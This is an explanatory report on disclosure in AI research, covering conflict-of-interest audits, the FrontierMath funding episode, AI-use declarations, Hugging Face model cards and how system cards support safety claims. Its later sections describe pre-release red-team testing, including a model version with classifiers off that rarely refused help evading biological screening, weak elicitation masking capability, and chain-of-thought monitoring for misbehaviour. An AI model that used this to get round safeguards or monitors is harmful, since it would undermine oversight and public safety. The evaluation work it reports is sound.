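*Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues, 2026), by the same four researchers, measured the gap in 295 articles on social media from *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and related journals. For each of the 1,210 authors, they looked up the years in which the person had worked for Meta, X, Google or Microsoft, received funding from them or collaborated with their employees. They counted a tie if it fell within the journal's disclosure period, which ranges from three to five years, and checked every job and grant by hand.

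| Evidence of a tie to industry | Share of articles |
|---|---|
| An author with an industry affiliation | 8% |
| A competing-interest statement that declares a tie | 13% |
| Any mention in the article, including affiliations and funding notes | 20% |
| Public records of a tie within the disclosure period | 49% |

In 227 of the articles, authors explicitly declared no competing interests. The records showed a tie for 42% of these, or about 95 articles.

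Whether all 95 declarations were false depends on how broadly one reads the journals' rules. Past collaboration was the most common tie, and a Microsoft grant counted as a tie even if the article was about Twitter. Some authors may reasonably have thought that neither needed declaring. But the mix of jobs, grants and collaborations was similar whether or not the article revealed a link, so collaboration does not explain why some articles revealed one and others did not.

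Public records also miss many ties. Bak-Coleman and colleagues compared them with the CVs of academic editors and found that the records included only 14% of the years in which a company had funded an editor. The team could not detect most consulting work, shares or unrestricted gifts. The 49% is therefore probably a minimum, though it uses a broad definition of a tie. Readers can't check individual cases, because the team withheld its dataset and core code to protect the people in the data.

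Some editors and reviewers had similar ties. Of the articles with an academic editor, 35% had an editor with a recent industry tie. About 30% of the 82 reviewers who had agreed to be named also had such a tie. None of these ties appeared in the published articles, although the reviewers may have told the journal about theirs privately.

Nobody appears to have checked the conflict declarations in AI papers against records of company payments. Medicine offers a baseline because the United States keeps a public register, Open Payments, of what companies pay physicians. *Extent, transparency and impact of industry funding for pelvic mesh research* compared the register with the declarations of 247 American physicians. Companies had paid 149 of them more than $100 in the relevant three years. Only 28 of the 149 declared a conflict, while 101 explicitly denied having one and 20 made no declaration.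 Many of the payments were small, and 54 of the physicians who did not declare a conflict had received between $100 and $1,000.

Counting only significant ties produces a lower figure. *Potential conflict of interest of SAGES annual meeting presentations* found that 82 of 683 authors (12%) at a surgical society's meetings in 2023 and 2024 had significant ties they did not disclose. It counts the other 88% as having disclosed appropriately, but most of them had no significant tie to disclose. Of the 165 authors who had one, half said they had nothing to declare.

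The register is of limited use for AI because it does not cover computer scientists. It can help with medical AI, as in Bergman, Patel and Shah (2025), *Characterizing industry payments for FDA-approved AI medical devices*. For most AI papers, an auditor would have to rely on grant lists, CVs and earlier publications, as Bak-Coleman and colleagues did.

### OpenAI and the FrontierMath benchmark

FrontierMath is a collection of very hard, mostly unpublished mathematics problems for testing AI models. Epoch AI, a non-profit that studies AI progress, announced it in November 2024. On 20 December, OpenAI presented its model o3, which scored just over 25% on FrontierMath, where earlier models had scored less than 2%. That day, a new version of the FrontierMath paper thanked OpenAI "for their support in creating the benchmark". The four previous versions had not mentioned the company, as a contractor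 pointed out in *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, a post on the forum LessWrong.

The acknowledgement was true, but it omitted what readers most needed to interpret the o3 score. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explained that OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems, owned them, and had access to the problems and solutions, except for 50 that Epoch was still finalising, for which OpenAI would receive only the problems. Epoch had not named OpenAI earlier because it needed OpenAI's permission, which it requested before the November announcement but received only ahead of the o3 launch.

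Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch AI's associate director, first wrote that Epoch's contract had prevented it from disclosing its funder. Epoch later added that it had been free to tell the contributing mathematicians that an AI company was sponsoring the work, but many of them never heard this. Besiroglu also referred to the hold-out set as if it existed, while Epoch's lead mathematician wrote that the team was still developing it. The economist Paul Romer, in *A Harsh Lesson About the World of Tech*, called the messaging "muddled" and objected that OpenAI would own even the hold-out problems.

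None of this shows that OpenAI trained o3 on the problems. Besiroglu reported a verbal agreement that OpenAI would not do so, and the lead mathematician believed the score was genuine, though Epoch had not yet verified it. But a company can benefit from a private test without training on it, for example by trying many small models on the problems and developing the designs that score best. Meyer (2025) reported in *‘Manipulative and disgraceful’: OpenAI’s critics seize on math benchmarking scandal* that Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of the industry, had used those words to describe the presentation of o3.

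Epoch now discloses much more. The benchmark's page, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, mentions the funding and OpenAI's exclusive access to part of the benchmark. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists further contracts with OpenAI and other AI developers. Like other outside evaluators, Epoch has been paid to evaluate some of these developers' models. The list gives amounts for most donations but for none of the company contracts.

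### Is an affiliation under the title enough?

A reader who sees "Google" under a paper's title already knows the authors' main competing interest, which is a good argument against making company employees repeat it in a separate statement. In Bosten and Kleinberg's sample, 1,574 papers had only industry authors, and a sentence saying that they work in industry would be boilerplate.

The argument fails for ties other than current employment, because an affiliation doesn't normally reveal a grant, a former job or a consulting contract. In the social media audit, 8% of articles had an industry affiliation, but 49% had some recent tie to industry. Readers of the FrontierMath paper could not have learned from its affiliations that OpenAI owned the problems.

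Affiliations are also of little use to reviewers at the main AI conferences, who normally don't see the authors' names. A disclosure can help reviewers if they receive it in time. For *AI Security Priorities* (2026), the research institute RAND gave reviewers the full conflict statement before they began and asked them whether the interviews, workshops or scoring could have favoured the organisations with a stake in the results.

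An explicit denial of industry ties also commits authors to a claim that others could show to be false. Listing only university affiliations doesn't, because it makes no claim about company money. Bak-Coleman and colleagues recommend that independent authors specifically deny funding, collaboration and employment. In their own similarly detailed statement, they disclose a $50,000 Meta grant from 2018 that named one of them as senior personnel, although he received no money from it.

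### How often authors declare AI use

The lowest estimate of how often authors declare their use of AI comes from He and Bu's *Academic Journals' AI Policies Fail to Curb the Surge* (2025). They classified the policies of 5,114 leading journals and found that about 70% had rules on AI writing tools. Almost all of these allowed the tools but required disclosure, and only 27 journals banned them. He and Bu then searched the full text of 75,172 papers published since 2023 for keywords, and used a language model to separate writing assistance from research on AI. They found 76 declarations, or 0.1%.

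That average understates how often authors now declare their use of AI. More than half of the papers date from 2023, and He and Bu did not know when each journal had introduced its rule. By early 2025 the rate had reached 0.43%. Some journals also ask for the declaration in a cover letter or the submission system, where readers never see it.

Other counts are much higher. *Authors Self-Disclosed Use of Artificial Intelligence in Research Submissions*, by AlFayyad, Zeegers and colleagues, counted how many authors disclosed AI use to BMJ Group, a medical publisher that has required disclosure at submission since April 2024. *What Changed in Engineering Writing After Generative AI Chat Assistants* (2026) counted declarations of AI use in published engineering articles and found them concentrated at Elsevier, which asks authors for a separate declaration. *Expectations and Practices around AI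 Disclosure in CS Research* covers two AI conferences.

| Papers | How authors are asked | Share declaring AI use |
|---|---|---|
| Journal articles, 2023 to early 2025 (He and Bu) | Usually by a rule in the journal's guidelines | 0.1% |
| Engineering articles, 2025 (*What Changed in Engineering Writing After Generative AI Chat Assistants*) | By a separate declaration at one publisher | 3.7% |
| BMJ Group submissions, 2024 (AlFayyad and colleagues) | By compulsory disclosure at submission | 5.7% |
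| EMNLP 2025 papers (*Expectations and Practices around AI Disclosure in CS Research*) | On the checklist or in the paper | 40% |
| ICLR 2026 submissions (*Expectations and Practices around AI Disclosure in CS Research*) | By encouraging a separate section | 64% |

Asking authors directly probably helps, as the concentration at Elsevier suggests, but the rows also differ in year and field. Even the BMJ rate seems low compared with surveys in which 50% to 76% of researchers said they used AI. But those surveys covered research in general, and a scientist who uses a chatbot at work may not have used it on a particular manuscript.

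At the AI conferences, authors mainly declare the uses of AI that readers care least about. Language editing appears in 96.5% of the ICLR statements and creating synthetic data in 2.1%. In a survey, 109 computer scientists rated synthetic data as the use most in need of disclosure and editing as among the least. Few papers may use such data, and authors who do may describe it in their methods section, so the low figure doesn't prove concealment. An auditor could check by first identifying papers with AI-generated data and then reading their declarations. Almost half of the ICLR statements also list tasks for which the authors did not use AI, which outsiders can rarely verify.

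### How far detector errors could move the estimate

He and Bu estimate that in early 2025 about 40 papers showed signs of AI writing for every one that declared it, which implies that roughly 17% of papers had such signs. They compared the adjectives in a large group of abstracts with typical human and AI usage and calculated the mixture that fit best, without identifying individual papers. A reader of Times Higher Education's *Fear of stigma blamed* (2026) objected that the suspected authors may not have used AI.

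A separate audit of medical papers makes it possible to test how much such errors matter. If a detector flags a share *s* of papers with AI text and wrongly flags a share *f* of the others, and *p* is the true share of papers with AI text, then

flagged share = *s* × *p* + *f* × (1 − *p*), so *p* = (flagged share − *f*) / (*s* − *f*)

*Rising Prevalence of Detected AI-Generated Text in Medical Literature* (2026) reports that a detector flagged 11.2% of papers by March 2025. Before chatbots were common, it flagged between 0% and 2.2% of papers each month, all presumably by mistake. It flagged only 40% of the papers whose authors disclosed using a language model, though some authors may have used one too lightly to reach the detector's threshold.

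| Assumption | True share of papers with AI text | Papers with AI text per declaration, at 0.43% declaring | The same, at 5.7% declaring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many false alarms (*f* = 2.2%), nothing missed (*s* = 100%) | 9% | 21 | 1.6 |
| No false alarms (*f* = 0%), most AI text missed (*s* = 40%) | 28% | 65 | 4.9 |

The calculation combines different samples, so it gives only a rough range. But detector errors cannot account for all of the gap that He and Bu found. For that, the detector would have to wrongly flag nearly 11% of human-written papers, about five times its error rate in its worst month before chatbots. Human writing may have changed since then, perhaps because researchers have picked up words that chatbots use often, but probably not by that much. The errors matter more at BMJ Group's rate, where the range runs from most users declaring their use to only one in five. *Estimating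 the prevalence of LLM-assisted text in scholarly writing* (2025) gives a range of 8% to 16% from several studies, which is closer to the lower estimate.

Detectors are far less reliable for judging a single paper. *AI and the research assistant* (2026) applied a strict detector to economics working papers. It flagged only about one in seven of the papers whose authors disclosed AI use, and about one in eight flagged papers carried a disclosure. The two groups are therefore nearly the same size but overlap little, partly because authors may disclose help with coding or data cleaning, which leaves no trace in an introduction.

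Alex Glynn, who works on research literacy at the University of Louisville, compares undeclared AI use to an undeclared conflict of interest. He told Bradford for *AI Policies Fail to Reduce Undisclosed AI Use* that he would call it "a lie". That is fair if an author used a chatbot to write the paper and answered "no" to a direct question about it, but too harsh if the author used AI to correct a few sentences and the journal exempts "light editing" without defining it. Glynn wants publishers to remove that ambiguity.

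## What do model cards and dataset cards omit or get wrong?

Nobody has to read a model card before it goes online, whereas editors and reviewers see a paper's declarations before publication. Developers who upload a model to Hugging Face can write the card themselves or let software write it. Hugging Face's *LLM Course documentation* says that cards are optional and that developers may leave sections out. Most audits of these cards count what is missing, and far fewer test whether the rest is accurate.

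### What Hugging Face asks for

Hugging Face's *Annotated Model Card Template* divides the work of writing a model card among three roles. The developer who trained the model supplies the training procedure and test results. A "sociotechnic", such as a lawyer or an ethicist, covers bias and risks. A project organizer describes the intended uses and acts as the contact for updates. One person can fill all three roles, and anyone who uploads a model alone has to.

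Developers should give facts such as the licence, the parent model, the training data and the hours of computing time, and list foreseeable misuses and known limitations. Hugging Face recommends breaking test results down by group, which was the main idea behind model cards, but concedes that developers mostly report overall scores. An assessment of harms to society, including whether the model is safe for children, is optional.

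A card can look finished even if the developer wrote almost none of it. D-Robotics' *lerobot modelcard template*, a copy of the template for the robotics software LeRobot, contains ready-made commands for training and running a model. If the developer doesn't supply a licence, the software prints "More Information Needed" instead. An auditor who counts cards, headings or words would treat such a page as documentation.

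Hugging Face's first dataset template covered technical details such as size and format. It also had questions about who created the dataset, who produced the language in it and who annotated it, according to *Reusable Templates and Guides For Documenting Datasets and Models* (2021).

### The 2022 snapshots

*What's documented in AI?* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024) examined all 74,970 models on Hugging Face on 1 October 2022 and found cards for 32,111 (42.8%, although the paper's text gives 44.2%). The models with cards accounted for 90.5% of downloads. *The State of Documentation Practices of Third-party Machine Learning Models and Datasets* (2023) reported a count from three months earlier, in which 40% of models and only 28% of datasets had non-empty cards.

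Liang and colleagues identified the sections of each card by searching its headings and text for keywords, such as "CO2" for environmental impact.

| Section | What developers should provide | Filled in, all 32,111 cards | Filled in, 100 most downloaded models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Data and procedure | 74.3% | 81% |
| Limitations | Known or foreseeable problems | 17.4% | 39% |
| Evaluation | Test data, measures and results | 15.4% | 47% |
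| Citation | The paper to cite | 14.4% | 67% |
| Environmental impact | Hardware, hours and carbon emissions | 2.0% | 9% |

They assigned 89.5% of sections to a category this way and took that as proof that the method was reliable, but the figure doesn't measure how many of the labels were correct. A keyword search can count a heading with nothing useful below it and miss a limitation that a developer mentions in passing. The rate for training is probably the most inflated, because almost any description of a model mentions its training. The ranking of the sections is more reliable than the exact rates.

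Software wrote most of the environmental sections. Of the 639, 542 matched the template of AutoNLP or AutoTrain, two tools that train a model and write part of its card. Only 97 cards, or 0.3% of all the cards, covered the subject in any other way. The automatic sections used standard wording but included the recorded emissions from training that particular model, which is more than most developers provided on their own.

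Limitations sections varied more. Developers discussed flaws in the data in 30% of them and flaws in the model in 27%. Some warnings are precise enough to test, such as one that a summarizing model may ignore everything after the first 1,024 tokens (the word fragments a model processes). Among the 100 most downloaded models, 89% of the limitations sections also contained a disclaimer, such as one against using the model in production, compared with 12% overall. Such disclaimers shift responsibility to the user without explaining what might go wrong.

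Dataset cards were also far more complete for popular datasets. *Navigating Dataset Documentation in ML*, an analysis of 7,433 cards, reports that 86.0% of those for the 100 most downloaded datasets had every suggested section filled in, compared with 7.9% of those for datasets with no downloads. The section on considerations for using the data, which covers social impact and limitations, made up only 2.1% of the text. Word counts somewhat exaggerate this shortfall, because describing a dataset's structure can take pages, while an important warning may need only one sentence.

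### Counts from 2025 and 2026

Hugging Face had about 75,000 models at the time of Liang and colleagues' count and has nearly three million now. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) found cards for 67% of 1.86 million models, with a median length of about 238 words. More models therefore have a card than in 2022, but developers did not necessarily write more cards themselves. Many models are adaptations of an existing one, and about 30% of these had a card containing the phrase "automatically generated" or "generated automatically". The share with automatically generated text is at least that high, since not all software labels the text it generates.

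The card of an adapted model was also, on average, only about half as long as its parent's. This is reasonable if the developer links to the parent's card and describes only what changed, but not if the shorter card leaves out new data or behaviour introduced by the adaptation.

*A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (Erfan, Ryan and Rahman, 2026) examined the 97,940 models with more than 100 downloads from a list of 2.94 million. It used a tool to turn each model's card and files into a machine-readable inventory.

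| Information in the inventory | Share of 97,940 models |
|---|---|
| Licence | 73% |
| Datasets | 39% |
| Technical limitations | 17% |
| Safety risks | 10% |
| Intended use, ethical considerations or test measures | 0% |

The zeros for intended use and test results can't be right, because Liang and colleagues had found many sections on both in 2022. The tool most likely fails to extract them, and Erfan and colleagues accept that its limits may have influenced which fields appear. Their most striking result, that only 211 models had a meaningful description, could also be an undercount, as could the 17% for limitations. Their comparisons between groups are more useful, because they applied the same tool to every model. It found technical limitations for 49% of models that had both a linked paper and a named dataset, and for 7% of those with neither.

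Disclosure rates can depend more on which models an auditor includes than on the year. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026) reports that 7.1% of 1.92 million models declared their training data in the card's metadata, the structured fields that software can read. The rate was 39% for the more popular models that Erfan and colleagues studied. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) reports that over 90% of 100 selected cards covered test measures, compared with about 15% of all cards in the study by Liang and colleagues.

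Rates for the whole site mostly describe models with hardly any audience. In *Learning From the Best*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026) started with 2.67 million models and kept those that were at least six months old and 300 megabytes in size. Of the 967,002 that remained, only 66,909 had two or more likes. A missing card matters little if nobody uses the model, so an estimate of how well cards serve readers should give more weight to models with many downloads.

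### Do developers overstate performance?

*Model Hubs and Beyond* (Kadasi, Kondam and colleagues, 2025) studied the 500 most downloaded Hugging Face models that classify text as positive, negative or neutral. Four annotators checked 39 elements of each model card by hand. They recorded information as partly available if it was under another heading or in a linked paper, so an unusual layout did not count as an omission.

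About 80% of the cards lacked details about the model, its training and its evaluation. Of all the cards, 68% had no information about training data, 96% had none about bias, risks and limitations, and 99% had none about unsuitable uses. Some omissions made the models hard to use. For 23% of the models, the output was a label such as "Label0", and neither the card nor a trial run showed whether that meant positive or negative.

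Kadasi and colleagues also report that about 88% of developers overstated their models' performance. They compared F1 scores, which run from 0 to 1 and combine how often a model's answers are right with how many of the true cases it finds. The 88% covers only roughly 130 of the 500 models, because about 60% of the cards gave no score, another 10% did not give the version of F1 that the study used, and 4% of the models produced errors when tested.

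Kadasi and colleagues could not repeat the developers' tests for those 130 because almost none of the cards specified the test data. They instead used three public datasets of tweets, Amazon reviews and financial news. If a model scored lower on these than its card reported, they counted the card's score as overstated.

Different test data could explain every one of these gaps. Models usually do worse on unfamiliar types of text, so even an honest developer could appear among the 88%. Suppose a developer accurately reports a score of 0.90 on hotel reviews, and the model then scores 0.60 on tweets. The drop is a reason not to rely on the model for tweets, but it doesn't make the 0.90 false. The evidence therefore doesn't support the claim about overstatement in Kadasi and colleagues' abstract. It does support the milder conclusion in the body of their paper, that many developers don't test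 their models on enough kinds of text.

Language makes the comparison even less fair. Judging by their names, about half of the 50 most downloaded models in the appendix are for languages other than English, including German, Arabic, Russian and Japanese. Kadasi and colleagues cite german-sentiment-bert as an example of popularity without quality because it ranked 12th in downloads but 266th on the easier tweets, which are in English. Kadasi and colleagues may also have had to guess what some unexplained labels meant, and a wrong guess would make correct answers count as errors.

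Kadasi and colleagues tested the models on the complete datasets, including the portions intended for training. This favoured the developers, because any model trained on the same data had already been given many of the answers. A further test on 1,000 new Reddit comments avoided this problem, and the average score was 0.41, compared with 0.74 on the cards. But Reddit comments are full of slang and sarcasm, and even the human annotators agreed only moderately about them (0.46 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement).

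To test fairly whether model cards overstate scores, an auditor would run each model on the data its developer tested it on. Kadasi and colleagues identified about 55 models trained on one of the three public datasets. An auditor could select those with a reported score, confirm with the developers that they had used the dataset's official test split, and run the models on it again. For most of the other cards, the scores are unverifiable rather than inaccurate, because the developers did not say what they tested on.

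### Missing and wrong licences

Licence labels are easier to check than performance, because the original authors have often published their terms somewhere. *The Data Provenance Initiative* (Longpre, Mahari and colleagues, 2023) traced the licences of 1,858 text datasets used to fine-tune language models, or adapt them after their initial training. Annotators collected every licence they could find on Hugging Face, GitHub and other sites, then looked for one that the original authors had given to the data rather than the accompanying code. They accepted a Hugging Face label only if the dataset's creator had uploaded it. They then sorted the licences by what users may do, and applied the strictest if a dataset had several.

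About 70% of the datasets had no specified licence on Hugging Face or GitHub. On Hugging Face, the stated licence category differed from the one the annotators assigned for 66% of datasets. That figure appears to include unlabelled datasets for which the annotators found a licence elsewhere, so it does not show that two-thirds of the labels were false. The annotators' search reduced the share without a known licence from over 72% to 30%. Careful users are more likely to break the authors' terms when a label is too permissive, as it was for 27% of the datasets, than when it is missing, because a missing label gives them a reason to investigate.

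These percentages describe a few large collections more than the field. Longpre and colleagues chose 44 popular collections, and five of them supplied 1,711 of the 1,858 datasets (92%). One collection consists of 277 datasets of program code, nearly all in different programming languages, so a single missing or mistaken licence could have counted hundreds of times. Longpre and colleagues also compared labels with the dataset authors' stated intentions, which may be legally wrong because someone who assembles a dataset from other people's writing does not necessarily own the rights to license it.

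Later audits followed licences from datasets and models to the products that developers build with them. Laufer and colleagues compared 320,065 adapted models with the models they were built from and found that 15% had a different licence. Most changes were from restrictive to permissive terms. The licence for Google's Gemma models prohibited certain uses and required anyone who shared an adapted version to include a copy of the agreement. When developers of adapted Gemma models changed the label, they most often chose Apache 2.0 or MIT, permissive licences without those restrictions. A person who relied on the new label could break Google's terms without knowing they existed.

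*From Hugging Face to GitHub* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2025) examined 364,000 datasets, 1.6 million models and 140,000 GitHub projects. When developers put a model into an application, they replaced restrictive terms with a permissive licence in 35.5% of cases.

A card that names the correct licence may still not meet that licence's conditions. The MIT licence, for instance, requires anyone who distributes the material to include the licence text and copyright notice, so naming the licence is not enough. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* reports that 96.5% of 3,338 datasets and 93.4% of 6,664 models had no separate licence file, though their cards may have named a licence.

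These audits can show that a label changed, but they can't always show that the change broke the rules, because a developer may have obtained permission privately. *Don't Trust the Label* (2026), another study of licences along the supply chain, cautions that labels are self-reported and may not reflect a work's legal status. Its sample excludes the great majority of models, which don't declare their training data. Nobody knows whether licence labels are more or less accurate for those models.

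### Does a better card attract more users?

Popular models tend to have more detailed cards. Wu and colleagues compared the top 10% of their 66,909 models with the bottom 80% and found that the popular models' cards were longer and had more code examples and links. Kadasi and colleagues found that a card's completeness correlated strongly with downloads (0.62) but only weakly with the model's performance (0.23 at most). Neither result shows that cards attract users, because developers may put more work into documenting a model once it has an audience, and well-known organizations may have both more users and more staff to write documentation.

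Liang and colleagues tested cause and effect by adding cards to existing models. They selected 42 that were among the 5,000 most downloaded, dated from 2021 or 2022, and had no card or one of at most 100 words. One of the researchers, a Hugging Face employee, wrote a card for each, which took 40 minutes and came to about 600 words on average. The team uploaded them in two batches in November 2022 and compared average weekly downloads in the three weeks before and after. As a control, it followed 92 similar models without new cards. The estimate for each batch was

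effect of the card = change in downloads with a new card − change in downloads without one

which removes any rise or fall that affected both groups equally.

| Cards uploaded in the week of | Models | Change with a new card (95% confidence interval) | Change in the control group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 November | 26 | +2.2% (−1.5% to +5.9%) | +2.4% |
| 14 November | 16 | +29.0% (+10.6% to +47.5%) | Not significant |

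The cards had no visible effect in the first, larger batch. The average rise for all 42 models was about 12%, almost entirely because of the 16 in the second batch. Liang and colleagues suggest that Thanksgiving may have hidden an effect in the first batch. This is unconvincing because the holiday fell in the three weeks after each upload, and the control group should have corrected for it anyway. In the second batch, a few models that became popular for unrelated reasons could have produced much of the increase.

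The trial therefore offers weak evidence that a detailed card can increase downloads, and none about how long an increase would last. It does show that even someone who did not build the model can write a card quickly. But such a card will mostly repeat what is already public, because only the developers can add unpublished facts, such as what they trained the model on or which tests it failed.

Downloads are also a poor measure of whether a card helps its readers. If a developer clearly explains on the card that a model works only in German, people who need English will not download it, even though the card helped them. A better experiment would give people a task and several models, vary what the cards contain, and record how often they choose a model that suits the task.

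## Do the safety claims in system cards follow from the evidence shown?

The main claim in a system card is that the model is safe enough to release, which is a conclusion the developer draws from dozens of tests. That conclusion may not follow from the results even if every number in the card is right, so it is harder to check than a licence label on a model card, which anyone can compare with the original licence.

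### Five steps from a test to a safety claim

Readers can follow the argument only if the developer supplies five things.

| Step | What the developer should show | What readers can't tell without it |
|---|---|---|
| Test | The task, with a sample question | Whether it resembles anything an attacker would need to do |
| Result | The score, its uncertainty and a comparison, such as experts' scores | Whether the score is high or low |
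| Threshold | The result that would have changed the conclusion, fixed before the test | Whether any result could have counted against release |
| Reason | Why this result implies safety | Whether the conclusion follows |
| Detail | The model version, tools, number of attempts, and who ran the test with what access | Whether other testers would have got more out of the model |

Details about the testing matter most when a score is low. A high score shows that a model can do the task, but a low one may only reflect poor elicitation, meaning that the testers didn't get the model's best performance. For example, if a model solves a problem in 15% of its attempts and the attempts are independent, its chance of at least one success in ten is 1 − 0.85¹⁰, or about 80%. Google DeepMind first reported a score of about 0.15 on its test of AI research skills, with one attempt per task. The score rose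 to about 0.72 when it was recalculated to allow several attempts.

### Biology tests in the 2025 reports

In spring 2025, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each concluded that their newest model had not reached a dangerous level of ability in biology. Anthropic concluded the same about Claude Sonnet 4, but not about the larger Claude Opus 4. Some of the results seemed to contradict these conclusions.

OpenAI gave its model o3 four tests of biological knowledge and troubleshooting. It described one as close to saturation, meaning that models score too well for the test to distinguish between them. On the other three, o3 matched or clearly beat human experts. OpenAI wrote that its models were "on the cusp of being able to meaningfully help novices" create known biological threats, but it did not explain how it knew that o3 had not reached that point. Anthropic mentioned thresholds for many of its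 tests but did not explain what most of those thresholds meant or which tests its conclusion depended on. It also noted repeatedly that Sonnet 4 was weaker than Opus 4, which doesn't show that Sonnet 4 was harmless.

The developers may have had good reasons. Making a weapon takes practical skill, equipment and materials, so a model could outperform experts on a written test and still be of little help to a novice. But a test that covers only some of the necessary skills can rule out danger only if the model fails it. If the model passes, the developer needs other evidence and should describe it in the report.

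Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, compared the reports on o3, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro with STREAM, a standard for reporting chemical and biological tests that they had helped to write. STREAM has 28 items, but some are alternatives, such as those for human and automatic grading, so no test in the comparison had to meet more than 23. For most tests, two of the three researchers scored the report independently, and then all three settled any disagreements. The companies could object before publication.

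| Report | Test | Items met at least partly |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, o3 | ProtocolQA, on laboratory protocols | 11 of 20 |
| OpenAI, o3 | Long-form biorisk questions | 8 of 22 |
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4 | Its best-reported test | 11 of 23 |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Its best-reported tests | 5 of 19 |

Sixteen of the 23 items were met partly or fully by at least one developer, so each developer could have improved by copying the others. No developer even partly met the remaining seven, which include a sample question, full details of elicitation, and the evidence that would have led to a different conclusion. All seven belong to three of the five steps: the test, the detail and the threshold.

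A missing comparison can make a result look less worrying. DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models. Reed and colleagues added experts' scores from other publications and found that Gemini beat the experts on three of six tests and was plausibly within the margin of error on the other three. The comparison on the Virology Capabilities Test favours Gemini, because the experts had to find every correct answer to a question, while Gemini had to pick only one. Even so, readers could not have known from DeepMind's chart that the model was near expert level.

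The same difference in format affected o3's results. In the easier format, o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59%, which looked like no progress. When SecureBio, the organisation behind the test, used the harder format, o3 scored 44% and o1 35%. SecureBio published its recommended method only after the o3 report, so OpenAI can't be blamed for departing from it. Anthropic tested Opus 4 on a private set of 33 questions about biological weapons. Without an example, readers cannot tell whether the questions called for simple facts or for planning.

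A high STREAM count shows that a developer reported a test well, not that it drew the right conclusion. Reed and colleagues also chose three of the most detailed reports of the time, so other developers probably did worse. Some reporting has improved since. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) puts the tests used to assess each level of biological ability in a separate section from "additional informational assessments", so readers can see which results determine the rating.

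Details of elicitation still seem to be rare. *Benchmark Contamination* (2026) examined 38 documents, a mix of system cards, benchmark papers and outside evaluations. Only 13% gave an elicitation budget, meaning how much effort the testers put into getting good answers, and 5% addressed direct contamination of the training data with test questions. These rates are for the whole mix, not for system cards alone.

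### Who ran the tests

A result also depends on who tested the model and what the developer allowed them to do. In *Audit Cards*, Staufer, Reuel and colleagues (2025) scored 20 evaluation reports that developers and outside groups published between 2023 and 2025.

| Information | Reports that give it (of 20) |
|---|---|
| The evaluators' expertise | 12 |
| Access to the model, computing power or time | 7 |
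| Whether anyone reviewed the report before publication | 4 |
| The evaluators' background | 3 |
| How evaluators were chosen, their conflicts of interest or their contracts | 3 |
| Which changes to the model would make the results obsolete | 0 |

Even the three reports that covered selection, conflicts or contracts mostly described the terms for people who supplied human comparison scores, not for the evaluators.

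Outside evaluators reported only slightly more than developers. The seven reports by the independent evaluation groups Apollo Research and METR and by government AI safety institutes average just under 1 on a scale from 0 to 2, compared with 0.8 for the 13 from developers. All seven scored zero on conflicts of interest and selection. This omission matters because developers give outsiders access voluntarily, so an evaluator who wants to test the next model has a reason not to offend them. The zeros don't show that any evaluator softened a finding. Staufer and colleagues scored only what the reports disclosed, and an evaluator who explained that nobody had reviewed the work would have got full marks for that item.

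### From missing abilities to safeguards

Developers can make two kinds of safety claims about a model. In a capability claim, they say the model cannot do something dangerous. In a safeguard claim, they accept that it might be able to, but say protective measures stop people from using that ability.

In 2025, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI began making safeguard claims about biology for their strongest models. OpenAI did the same for cybersecurity in August 2026, when it announced that it could not rule out "critical cyber capabilities" in a new model. OpenAI says a model reaches Critical, the top level in its safety framework, if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help. This threshold existed before the test, but people could still disagree about what counts as "many" or "hardened". EconoTimes' *OpenAI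 Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) reports that both GPT-6.2 models, Astra and Sol, are now rated Critical for cybersecurity and High for biology and chemistry.

A developer that assumes its model is dangerous no longer has to argue that strong test results do not show danger. The case for release then depends on safeguards, such as training the model to refuse, classifiers (separate programs that block dangerous requests or answers), checks on customers, and security against theft of the model.

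When outsiders try and fail to get past these safeguards, that is only weak evidence that the safeguards work. If 300 attempts all fail, we can be 95% confident only that the success rate is below about 1% (3/300). That limit applies only to attempts like those tested, and real attackers look for new methods and can try many more times.

Outsiders also can't see which safeguard produced a refusal. For SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), OpenAI gave the testers several versions of the model three weeks before its release, including one with full safeguards, one with its biological classifiers switched off, and one with no biological safeguards at all. With the classifiers off, an early version rarely refused requests for help evading biological screening, although earlier models tested this way had refused. SecureBio reported the problem, and OpenAI supplied a new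 version that refused every request. Versions with full safeguards had refused throughout, so a tester with access only to those would have missed the weakness.

Safeguards can also change after the card appears, even if the model stays the same. Anthropic later explained that it had deliberately launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 "with almost all biology queries blocked". In August, Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that the company had reduced these blocks by about 85% to avoid refusing harmless requests, while still barring work in areas such as virology. The change may well have been sensible, but tests of the June safeguards don't show how well the August ones work.

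Safeguards make capability claims harder to check too. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that Fable 5 passed requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, on roughly 8% of the tasks in one independent index. Testers therefore had to choose between scoring Fable 5 alone and scoring the combination that customers would use. They couldn't test Mythos 5, the version with fewer restrictions, instead because Anthropic had not released it publicly.

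Some developers also monitor a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it answers, for signs of misbehaviour. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) compared what Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind disclose about how well this works. All three now publish results, and OpenAI reported a notable decline for GPT-6 Astra. But Anthropic defines and measures some of the concepts differently, so readers can't easily compare its results with the others'. Protection against theft is even harder for outsiders to assess, because they can't lawfully test it by trying to break in and steal a model, as they can test a public model's behaviour by sending it prompts.

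### The card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5

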